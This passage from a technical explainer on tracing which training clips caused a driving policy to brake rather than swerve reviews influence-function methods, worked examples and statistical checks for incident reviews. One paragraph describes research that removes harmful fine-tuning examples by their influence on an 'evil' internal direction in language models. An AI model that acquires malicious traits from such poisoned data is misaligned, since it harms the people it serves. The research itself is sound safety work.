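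To test the values, Xu and colleagues sorted the synthetic pool into five equal groups and retrained DiffusionDrive five times, leaving out one group each time. Training with the full pool gave a score of 84.31.

| Group removed | Change in overall score | 95% interval | Change in comfort | Change in no-collision score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest values | +0.70 | +0.24 to +1.16 | +4.84 | +0.15 |
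| Second lowest | +1.41 | +0.97 to +1.85 | +4.47 | +0.78 |
| Middle | −0.05 | −0.52 to +0.42 | +0.53 | +0.02 |
| Second highest | −0.40 | −0.86 to +0.07 | −5.72 | +0.42 |
| Highest values | −1.30 | −1.76 to −0.86 | −14.95 | −0.15 |

Removing low-valued groups helped and removing high-valued ones hurt, with a rank correlation of −0.90 between value and effect. However, there were only five groups. Of their 120 possible orders, five match the prediction at least this well, so the one-sided p-value is 0.042 and the two-sided one is 0.083. The 0.037 in the paper's main text comes from a formula for large samples. The team trained with a single random seed, so the intervals don't include differences between training runs.

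The last two columns matter more for the running case. The most valuable group mainly improved comfort, and removing it hardly changed the collision score. Removing the second most valuable group slightly reduced collisions. These values describe overall driving, so a demonstration could rank high without affecting whether the car brakes or swerves.

The method worked well for choosing training data. DiffusionDrive scored 88.3 when trained on the top quarter of the pool, compared with 85.7 on a random quarter and 85.5 on the whole pool. The other two planners did best with three quarters of the pool.

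Xu and colleagues then valued the same demonstrations separately for each planner and found almost no correlation between the rankings (0.03 to 0.11). Any two planners' top quarters overlapped by about 15% (shared demonstrations as a proportion of those in either), compared with 14% expected by chance. The team concludes that a demonstration has no value apart from the planner that learns from it. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because the estimates for DiffusionDrive and MeanFuser used a single random draw per demonstration. Repeating the estimates for one planner with different draws would show how much, but the paper doesn't report such a test. Until that is done, an investigator shouldn't use influence scores from a different driver, even one trained on the same clips.

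To study an incident, the investigator could keep the projected gradients and the substitute for H, but use the gradient of the margin in one scene instead of the 4,000 calibration scenes. LTF would need a different target because it outputs a single path without scores or randomness. One option is the path's distance from a given swerve minus its distance from a given stop, which grows as the path comes closer to braking. *PAD* takes gradients only from the part of each planner that produces the trajectory, so a clip that changed the choice through the image encoder would score too low.

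### Tracing a strategy or a safety violation

Robotics offers a closer match to the question of braking or steering. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, define the "action influence" of a demonstration step as its influence on ln π(a | s), the log-probability of one action in one situation. The brake-steer margin is a difference between two such log-probabilities, so its influence is also a difference:

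influence on margin = influence on braking − influence on steering

If a lane-change clip has an influence of −0.5 on the braking command and +1.5 on the steering command, its influence on the margin is −0.5 − 1.5 = −2.0. Keeping the two parts separate shows whether a clip raised the margin by increasing the braking command or by decreasing the steering command.

Agia and colleagues combined these influences into a score for each demonstration. They ran the finished policy repeatedly, then added the action influences from successful runs and subtracted those from failed runs. A demonstration that made the robot's actions in failed runs more likely gets a low score.

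In one *CUPID* experiment, a robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf, either by sliding it or by picking it up and putting it down. The training data contained twice as many slides as pick-ups, and the trained policy always slid the bin. The team then shifted the weight inside the bin, which the robot couldn't see, and every slide failed. *CUPID* attributed the failures to the sliding demonstrations. After the team selected data using *CUPID*'s scores and retrained the policy, the robot picked up the bin more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of its attempts.

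This comes close to tracing a choice between two manoeuvres. Every attempt was a slide and every slide failed, so the demonstrations that lowered success were the same ones that had made the robot slide. In driving, however, a swerve may succeed in one run and fail in the next. A score based on success would then mix the causes of the choice with the causes of the outcome, which the margin avoids.

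In a second experiment, a robot had to pull out a book horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top, but in the training data each movement mostly occurred with one background colour. The policy relied on this misleading cue and succeeded in 44% of attempts. Selecting data by influence raised this to 84%. A method that compared the states in failed and successful runs attributed the failures to the stacked book rather than the colour. Influence scores might likewise reveal that a car brakes because of grey skies, if the clips responsible for the braking have those in common.

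Data selected with a small policy also improved π₀, a large general-purpose robot model. The near-zero correlations in *PAD* may reflect a difference in the data. Agia and colleagues suggest that clumsy demonstrations and unreliable strategies would harm any policy. A pool of synthetic drives may contain fewer such flaws, in which case the ranking would depend more on the particular planner. Agia and colleagues' real-world datasets were also small, with 120 to 160 demonstrations per task, and they estimate that scoring a full dataset takes about as much computation as training the policy.

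If the car in the running case hit the obstacle, the investigator may care about the collision as much as the choice. *IF-CPS* replaces the margin with a smooth penalty for breaking a safety limit:

penalty = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βg))

Here *g* is positive when the car is over the limit, for instance when its clearance is too small, and β sets how sharply the penalty begins. With β = 10 and distances in metres, the penalty is 0.305 when the car is 0.3 m over the limit, but only 0.005 when it is 0.3 m within it. The gradient therefore comes almost entirely from moments when the car is close to the limit or past it.

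The method averages this safety influence with two others. One gives earlier moments more weight, because early errors grow. The other gives a moment more weight the more the physical system has amplified small disturbances by then, which requires a model of how the system moves. Li and colleagues get that model from known equations and leave learned models for future work. A world-model driver already contains a learned model that could be used instead.

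They tested the combination on six small control tasks, including balancing a pole, flying a simulated quadrotor and regulating the temperature in a building. Each controller was a network with two layers of 64 units, trained to imitate 100 demonstrations. They corrupted 5% to 20% of the demonstrations and used AUROC to measure how well the influence scores separated the corrupted demonstrations from the rest.

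| Task, share corrupted | Random scores | Standard influence | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 10% | 0.49 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum, 15% | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Building temperature, 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Lunar lander, 10% | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Quadrotor, 5% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

The paper's text reports 18 wins, two ties and four losses against standard influence functions, but its results table shows 20 wins, three ties and one loss. Standard influence was a weak baseline, scoring below 0.5 in 11 of the 24 settings, which the five-step approximation of the curvature may partly explain. Each result is an average over three runs, and some quadrotor scores varied by 0.47 between runs. Success also dropped sharply in places, such as for the pendulum between 10% and 15%.

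Finding corrupted demonstrations is also easier than explaining an ordinary choice, since an investigator usually faces millions of clips with nothing wrong in them. Safety influence alone can't explain why the car braked rather than swerved, because clips that taught the driver to stop and clips that taught it to swerve may both have reduced the penalty.

### Following a clip through imagined rollouts

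The planners and robots above learned directly from demonstrations. In a driver like Think2Drive, a recorded clip instead affects the policy through imagined rollouts. The chain rule extends the influence formula to this case. The extension below is a derivation, not an experimental result.

Let *w* be the weights of the world model and *p* those of the policy. H_w is the curvature of the world model's loss, and H_p is the curvature of J, the policy's loss in imagined rollouts. Giving a clip *z* a little more weight has these effects:

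1. The world model changes: dw/dε = −H_w⁻¹∇ℓ(z).
2. It now generates different rollouts, which change the gradient of J by C · dw/dε. The matrix C contains the derivatives of the policy's gradient with respect to the world model's weights.
3. The policy moves until its gradient is zero again: dp/dε = −H_p⁻¹ C · dw/dε.
4. The margin changes by both routes:

I(z) = ∇_w m · dw/dε + ∇_p m · dp/dε

The first term measures the clip's effect on the latent state that the policy receives for the scene, which the clip can change because the encoder is part of the world model. The second term measures the clip's effect through imagined practice.

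The influence through the encoder and the influence through the policy can have opposite signs. Suppose each network has one weight, with H_w = 2 and ∇ℓ(z) = −0.4, so that dw/dε = 0.2. If C = −3 and H_p = 1.5, then dp/dε = 0.4 for the policy's weight. With ∇_w m = −0.5 and ∇_p m = 1, the total influence is −0.1 + 0.4 = +0.3. An investigator who traced only the encoder would get −0.1 and wrongly conclude that this clip favoured steering.

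C takes the most computation, because it requires differentiating the policy's gradient a second time, back through rollouts of 15 steps. The rollouts are random, so the investigator has to average over many of them. The investigator never has to write out C in full, because only its product with the vector H_p⁻¹∇_p m is needed. Once that product has been computed for an incident, each clip needs only one gradient and one dot product, as before. But the critic adds another network with its own curvature, and clips that served as starting points for rollouts need a further term. WoTE is simpler here, because it did not learn from imagined practice.

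The step from a training clip to the world model's predictions is the one with tested methods, at least when the world model is a video generator like those in DreamerAD or at comma.ai. Motive, a method by Wu and colleagues, finds the training clips that shaped the motion in a generated video. Ordinary influence scores tend to pick clips that look similar, with the same objects or background. Motive tracks how far each point moves between frames and weights the loss by this movement, so still regions contribute little to the gradient.

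They applied Motive to text-to-video generators, using 10,000 clips from a general video dataset and 50 query videos of movements such as rolling, bouncing and falling. Fine-tuning a generator on the top-ranked tenth of the clips raised its score for the amount of motion to 47.6%, compared with 43.8% when clips were selected without the motion weighting, 42.0% with all the clips and 41.3% with a random tenth. People comparing pairs of videos preferred Motive's version in 47% of cases and the version without motion weighting in 33%. The chosen clips averaged only 4.3% more movement than the lowest-ranked tenth, so Motive was not simply selecting the clips with the most movement.

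Motive leaves out the curvature and rescales every gradient to the same length. In the two-weight example, it would give A and B the same score, 0.71. Such scores can rank clips, but the investigator can't add them up to predict a change in the margin. Motive also evaluates the generator at one fixed noise level, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.66 with one based on ten levels. Before the team standardised the number of frames, the scores had a correlation of 0.78 with clip length.

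Driving would add another problem because the camera moves. In the running case, the edge of a 2 m wide obstacle 20 m ahead moves across the view at about 2 degrees per second, while a post 5 m ahead and 5 m to the side moves at about 95 degrees per second. Motive's weighting would therefore fall mostly on the roadside and give the obstacle almost no weight. An investigator would first have to subtract the image motion caused by the car's movement, or weight the region around the obstacle directly. Even then, the method would only identify clips that shaped how the world model predicts a swerve or a stop. Estimating their effect on the policy would still require C.

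Reinforcement learning adds a different kind of indirect effect, because the policy's behaviour determines what it experiences next. *A Snapshot of Influence* scores each record only within the training round in which the agent used it, by taking the dot product of the record's gradient and the target's gradient. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also follows a record through later rounds, and separates its effect on later weight updates from its effect on which experience the agent collects. In a game about landing a spacecraft, some records that looked harmful within one round helped in the long run. Scoring within a single round also tended to overrate records from late in an episode.

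On two simulated walking robots, their estimates had correlations of 0.19 and 0.22 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a plain gradient dot product. Leaving out the effect on later experience made almost no difference. This doesn't show that C can be dropped too, because the environment in these tests stayed fixed while the policy changed, whereas removing a clip from a world-model driver's training data changes the simulated environment itself. The tests also covered only two rounds of training.

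### Influence on an internal feature

The scenes that activate the feature for queues of stopped cars most strongly are not necessarily the ones that created it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, offer a way to look for the latter. They replace the test example with the activation of an internal direction, either a probe's or a sparse autoencoder's. With *f* for the feature's activation in the incident, the influence of a clip is

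I_f(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

They tested this on language models fine-tuned on datasets in which half the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice. They ranked the examples by their influence on an internal direction for "evil", removed the top ones and trained again. The retrained models were less malicious, and this ranking worked better than ranking by influence on individual test answers. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, about as long as with ordinary influence functions.

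Kowal and colleagues also derive faster versions by dropping parts of the formula. Replacing both H and the matrix that links the training example to the test case with the identity gives a score that depends only on the feature's direction and the gradient at that layer. A cruder version, which took 57 seconds, uses only the feature's activation on each training example. Sorting clips by this activation produces the same list of top scenes that an investigator would use to name the feature. That list is therefore also a rough estimate of influence, but it is known to favour examples that match what the model already does, and training on those changes little.

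Someone investigating the driving policy would want two rankings of the training scenes, one by influence on the queue feature and one by influence on the margin. If the policy learned from simulated rear-end crashes to brake when the queue feature is active, those crashes might appear only in the ranking for the margin.

### Estimates for the groups in the running case

Suppose the car's driver learned from 100,000 clips, and the investigator computes each clip's influence on the margin and adds up the influences by group. The last column gives the earlier retraining results as changes from the average margin of +0.28. All the numbers are invented.

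| Group removed | Clips | Average influence | Estimated change | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | 500 | +10 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Near misses | 350 | +20 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Hard braking and near misses | 850 | +14 | −0.12 | −0.26 |
| Swerves | 400 | −35 | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Stops behind queues | 9,000 | +3 | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Ordinary following | 60,000 | −0.25 | +0.15 | −0.05 |

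Queue stops have the most combined influence on the choice to brake because there are so many of them. Each one has less than a sixth of the influence of a near miss, so a ranking of single clips would put near misses at the top and queue stops far down. The investigator should therefore add up influence by group before drawing conclusions from the ranking.

The estimate for removing two groups together is always the sum of their separate estimates, so it can't show that hard braking and near misses each compensate when the other is removed. The estimate for ordinary following has the wrong sign because removing 60% of the data is too large a change for it to be accurate. With the queue stops removed, the estimated margin is +0.01, at which the car still brakes, but the retrained driver swerves. The estimates are good enough here to pick out the queue stops as the first group to test by retraining.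 Testing only that group takes one new set of training runs instead of one for every group.

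## Checking an attribution before relying on it

Suppose the investigator reports that the car braked because its driver had learned from stops behind queues. Someone else, perhaps a safety manager at the carmaker or an official at a regulator, then has to accept or reject that explanation. This reviewer should ask for five results, in this order:

1. The choice changes from braking to steering when engineers remove the queue stops and train the driver again.
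2. The choice stays the same when they remove equally many comparable scenes instead.
3. Both results hold over several training runs.
4. Both hold for slightly changed versions of the incident.
5. The changed choice leads to a different outcome in closed loop.

An influence estimate can't replace the retraining, because the two can disagree, as they did about the queue stops in the invented example above. The reviewer should also check that the retrained driver moves left. If it neither brakes nor steers, it has probably just become a worse driver.

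Removing 9,000 random clips is a weak comparison, because most clips have little to do with stopping. The random removals by Irfan and colleagues had the same weakness. A stricter comparison removes 9,000 stops at red lights with similar speeds and decelerations. If this also makes the driver steer instead of brake, it learned to brake from stopping in general, and the report shouldn't single out queues.

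For the changed versions, the investigator could combine speeds of 58, 60 and 62 km/h with gaps of 19, 20 and 21 m. The earlier formulas give enough room for either manoeuvre in all nine scenes if the controls respond instantly. An explanation that works only at 60 km/h and 20 m probably describes a near tie between braking and swerving. Testing ten trained drivers on all nine scenes still counts as ten training runs, not 90, because each driver uses the same weights in every scene.

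The closed-loop test distinguishes the cause of the choice to brake from the cause of the crash. If the retrained driver starts to swerve but still hits the corner of the obstacle, the queue stops may explain why the car braked but not why it crashed.

### How many training runs are enough

Suppose engineers train ten drivers with the queue stops and ten without them, each with a different random seed. In the replayed incident, nine of the first ten brake, compared with four of the second ten. Under Fisher's exact test, this difference is weak evidence of an effect, even though it looks large.

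Of the 20 drivers, 13 braked. If the queue stops made no difference, each of the 77,520 possible sets of 13 drivers was equally likely to be the set that braked. In 2,220 of these sets, at least nine drivers are from the group trained with the queue stops, and in another 2,220 at least nine are from the other group. The probability of a split at least this uneven is therefore 4,440 / 77,520, or about 0.057, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

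The evidence is weaker still if the investigator tried six groups of scenes and reported only the most striking one. Even if none of the groups mattered, the chance that at least one would look this convincing could be as high as 34%. The reviewer should ask how many groups the investigator tested, and whether the investigator chose the queue stops before seeing the retraining results.

With 20 runs in each group and the same proportions (18 and 8 drivers braking), the probability falls to about 0.002. Measuring the margin takes less computation than doubling the number of runs, and it records how close each choice was, which a count of brakes and swerves does not. Suppose the ten margins in each group average +0.28 with the queue stops and −0.05 without them, with a standard deviation of 0.22 in both groups. Drivers with such margins would brake in about 90% and 41% of runs, much as in the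 example, but a t-test on the margins gives a probability below 0.005.

Small effects remain impractical to detect either way. In the earlier table, removing the hard-braking clips lowered the margin by 0.06. With the same standard deviation, engineers would need about 210 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size.

### The effect of data as a shift in a distribution

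Because training is random, a dataset doesn't determine one driver, only how likely each possible driver is. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore define the influence of a training example as the difference it makes to the distribution of trained models. Applied to a group of clips, let X be the margin of a driver trained with the group, and Y the margin of one trained without it. The difference between their distributions can then take several forms:

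- mean influence: mean(X) − mean(Y)
- variance influence: variance(Y) − variance(X)
- Wasserstein influence: the distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other

For two bell curves, the version of the Wasserstein distance in the paper is √((difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²). For the queue stops, this is 0.33, all of it from the difference in means. Suppose removing a group of clips with stationary lorries leaves the mean at +0.28 but widens the standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.60. The mean influence is zero, but the Wasserstein influence is 0.38, and the share of drivers that brake falls from 90% to 68%. Those clips made braking more dependable, which an investigator who compared only averages would miss.

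Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a case like this in a small regression task. Removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made predictions vary much more from one retrained model to the next.

Even with a fixed random seed, removing one example can change which later examples share a training step, and small changes can grow until training ends with quite different weights. In the paper's test of the consequences for an image classifier, the team removed 5,000 training images that influence functions marked as harmful. Accuracy improved more when the team chose the images by their average influence over ten training runs than when it chose them separately for each run.

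The same work explains why influence estimates often fail to predict what happens when one example is left out. The effect of one example is tiny compared with the variation between runs, so the predicted and measured effects are almost uncorrelated for single runs. They agreed closely when averaged over many runs. An investigator who checks one clip's influence with a single retraining will therefore learn almost nothing.

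How consistently an example matters can be as important as its average effect. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, compare two examples, one whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and one whose removal raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs. The average effects are equal, but someone who retrains once will probably notice only the first. *f-INE* measures influence by how easily one could tell from the result of training whether the example was in the data. For the queue stops, the two average margins differ by 0.33, which is 1.5 times the standard deviation of 0.22.

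An example's influence score can depend heavily on the order of the training data. In one experiment with a small network trained on handwritten digits, researchers swapped the positions of two examples and left the rest of the order unchanged. One of the two received a high influence score when the network saw it early and a much lower score when the network saw it later.

These measures all describe drivers trained in a certain way, not the one car in the incident, so the reviewer should insist that the report state which it explains.

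### Errors in following a scene through training

Trajectory-based attribution methods estimate a clip's influence in one particular training run by following its effect through the later training steps. Here "trajectory" means the path that the weights take during training, not the path of the car. Unlike the influence formula in the previous section, these methods don't assume that training ended at a minimum, but they introduce errors of their own.

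In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared such estimates with actual retraining. They removed one example from one training step, repeated the rest of the run and measured how the loss on a test example changed. The largest avoidable error arose because the usual attribution formulas assume plain gradient descent, while most modern networks use AdamW, a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes).

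Unlike plain gradient descent, AdamW rescales the step for each weight. Suppose two weights have gradients of 0.01 and 1. Plain gradient descent moves the second weight 100 times as far as the first, but AdamW's first step moves both by almost the same amount. An attribution formula that assumes plain gradient descent would therefore badly understate a training clip's effect through the first weight.

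The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and measured influence, where 1 is perfect agreement. All the networks trained with AdamW.

| Network | Step size | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 10⁻³ | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Small digit classifier | 10⁻⁵ | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, a language model | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
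| Llama 3.2-1B, a larger language model | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Matching the optimiser helped in every case, but larger steps still made the estimates worse. The estimates also got worse when more training steps followed the removed example, because each step adds a small error. For examples near the end of training, the corrected formula ranked the effects almost perfectly. Estimates for a learned driver are therefore least reliable for the clips it saw earliest, including those from which it may have learned what a stationary car looks like.

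Deng and colleagues also derived a warning sign that estimates the size of the error for each example without retraining. On two small image networks, its rank correlation with the true error size was 0.83 to 0.89. They did not test reinforcement learning or the diffusion models behind many video generators, so their results are not evidence that estimates for a driver like Think2Drive or DreamerAD are reliable.

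MAGIC, a method by Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), works backwards through every training step to compute exactly how the final result would respond to a tiny change in each example's weight. Removing an example is a larger change, so exact scores can still give wrong predictions. In a harder test, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) checked this in *MathaMAGICal* on language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. They scored blocks of training text, removed sets of blocks and retrained from the same starting point.

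The calculation failed on a full run of 30,518 steps. The numbers it passes backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step, a factor of at least 10⁵² over the whole run, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the growth produced finite scores, but they hardly predicted the retraining results.

| Part of training scored | Model size | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Full run, growth capped, two seeds | 86 million weights | 0.22 and 0.17 |
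| 400 steps | 86 million | −0.08 |
| 200 steps | 86 million | 0.28 |
| 100 steps | 86 million | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 100 steps, four stages of learning | 152 million | 0.86 to 0.99 |

(The larger model also processed twice as many blocks per step as the smaller one did in the three short tests, so the last row doesn't show that size helps.)

A simple dot product of gradients scored only −0.08 to 0.21 on the same kind of test, even though its ranking looked sensible, with arithmetic among the helpful blocks and web text among the harmful ones. Likewise, a list of influential clips full of emergency stops may impress a reviewer, but that is no evidence that the list is right.

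Patterns across whole families of text carried over to other training runs, but the rankings of single blocks did not, with correlations of at most 0.09. Lee and colleagues tested the family patterns by continuing training without one family at a time, with three seeds for each. The model then solved an average of 148 of 200 test problems when they removed random blocks, 126 when they removed single arithmetic facts, and none when they removed the worked examples.

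Even that last result has two possible explanations. The worked examples were the only family in the test's format, so removing them may have weakened the model's grasp of the format rather than its arithmetic. In the running case, the queue stops might be the only clips that show the back of a stationary car at close range. Removing them could make the driver brake less because it no longer recognises the obstacle, rather than because it has lost a habit of braking behind queues. Probing the retrained driver for the obstacle's distance would help distinguish the two explanations.

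Comparing removals of equal size can also mislead, because they may leave different mixes of scenes. In a language-model example, removing 3,200 blocks of web text left training data that was 57% arithmetic, compared with 50% after random removal, and the model solved 15 more problems. This comparison can't show whether the model benefited from less web text or from more arithmetic. The reviewer should therefore ask for the mix of scenes that remained after each removal, as well as the number removed.

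### When only the finished driver is available

A regulator or an outside expert may receive the car's final weights and the training data, but not the training code or any saved intermediate versions. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that the expert must then ask how sensitive the finished driver is to a clip, because nobody can go back and measure how much the clip contributed to it.

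To check an attribution to a particular clip, the expert trains the finished model a little further, once on all the data and once without that clip. Subtracting the first result from the second removes the effect of the extra training itself. The expert repeats this with different random orders of the data and averages the differences. Wei and colleagues used 100 orders but found that 10 or 20 gave most of the benefit.

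They tested gradient-based methods against this standard on tabular data, images and text. Plain gradient dot products matched it well at first, but less well as the extra training continued. Influence functions that use the curvature were steadier but never matched it as well as the dot products did at their best. All the methods matched poorly on images and text. A driving network that uses camera images is closer to those cases than to small tables of data.

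Sensitivity can also miss clips that mattered a great deal earlier in training. If the driver now handles every queue stop perfectly, the clips of queue stops have gradients near zero, and further training without them would change the driver little, even if they had taught it to brake. An outside expert who finds low sensitivity to these clips can't rule them out as the source of the braking.

### When methods disagree

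When two methods point to different causes, they may be measuring different things. Suppose that, in another incident, a probe reads friction from the latent state. Editing the state to lower friction raises the margin by 0.20, while random edits change the margin by at most 0.03, so the driver uses friction in this choice. The influence estimates, however, point to ordinary car-following scenes and hardly any emergency stops.

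Both can be true, because the edit shows what the finished driver uses, while the influence estimates concern what it learned from. If people in the car-following clips keep larger gaps and brake earlier on wet roads, the driver could have learned from them to brake more readily when the road looks slippery. The effect of the edit fits this account, since less grip pushed the driver towards braking even though the stopping and steering distances worked out earlier favour steering on a slippery road.

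Engineers can test the connection by removing the car-following clips recorded on wet roads and training again. They must derive a new friction edit for each retrained driver, because its latent state will be arranged differently. If the effect of the edit falls from 0.20 to about 0.03, the wet-road clips taught the driver to use friction in this choice. If the effect stays at 0.20 while the margin changes, friction and the car-following clips affected the choice separately.

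Methods can also give different answers to the same question. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) measured how consistent several influence methods' rankings were across random seeds and saved versions of a model for tabular data. Influence functions scored 0.85 and TracIn, which adds up gradient dot products over training, scored 0.80. Adding up the scores of training tasks generated by the same process raised these to 0.91 and 0.84. But two repeatable methods can still identify different tasks because they define influence differently, so repeating one method can't resolve its disagreement with another. Engineers should remove an equal number of the scenes each method identifies, retrain the driver separately for each method, and compare the results.

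Analyses may also agree on the general direction but disagree about details. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces the behaviour of language models through their internal features, compared results from different samples of 2,000 prompts. The overall pattern of feature weights was similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the lists of the five most important features overlapped by only 25% to 67%. If two analyses of the car both find that features for stationary traffic favour braking but rank different ones first, the reviewer can accept the broad finding and leave out the ranking.

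### What a report may claim

The wording of the conclusion should match the strongest evidence that survived these checks.

| Evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| A search found scenes like the incident | "Similar scenes were in the training data." |
| Changing an internal feature moves the margin, and the feature is active in these scenes | "The driver responded to something it also detects in these scenes." |
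| An influence estimate names the scenes, without a retraining test | "These scenes may have favoured braking." |
| Further training of the finished driver with and without the scenes moves the margin | "The driver's choice is sensitive to these scenes." |
| Over several runs, removing the scenes lowers the margin clearly more than removing comparable ones | "These scenes made drivers trained in this way more likely to brake." |
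| In addition, most drivers trained without the scenes steer, also in slightly changed versions of the incident | "Without these scenes the driver would probably have steered." |

Only a closed-loop test allows the report to add that the car would probably have missed the obstacle.

The last two wordings in the table are easy to confuse. Suppose 18 of 20 drivers brake with the queue stops and 8 of 20 brake without them. That is strong evidence that the queue stops made braking more likely. But if 12 of the 20 drivers without the queue stops steer, the 95% confidence interval for the true steering rate is 36% to 81%, so steering might not be the more common choice. If 16 of the 20 steered, the interval would be 56% to 94%, and the reviewer could accept "would probably have steered".
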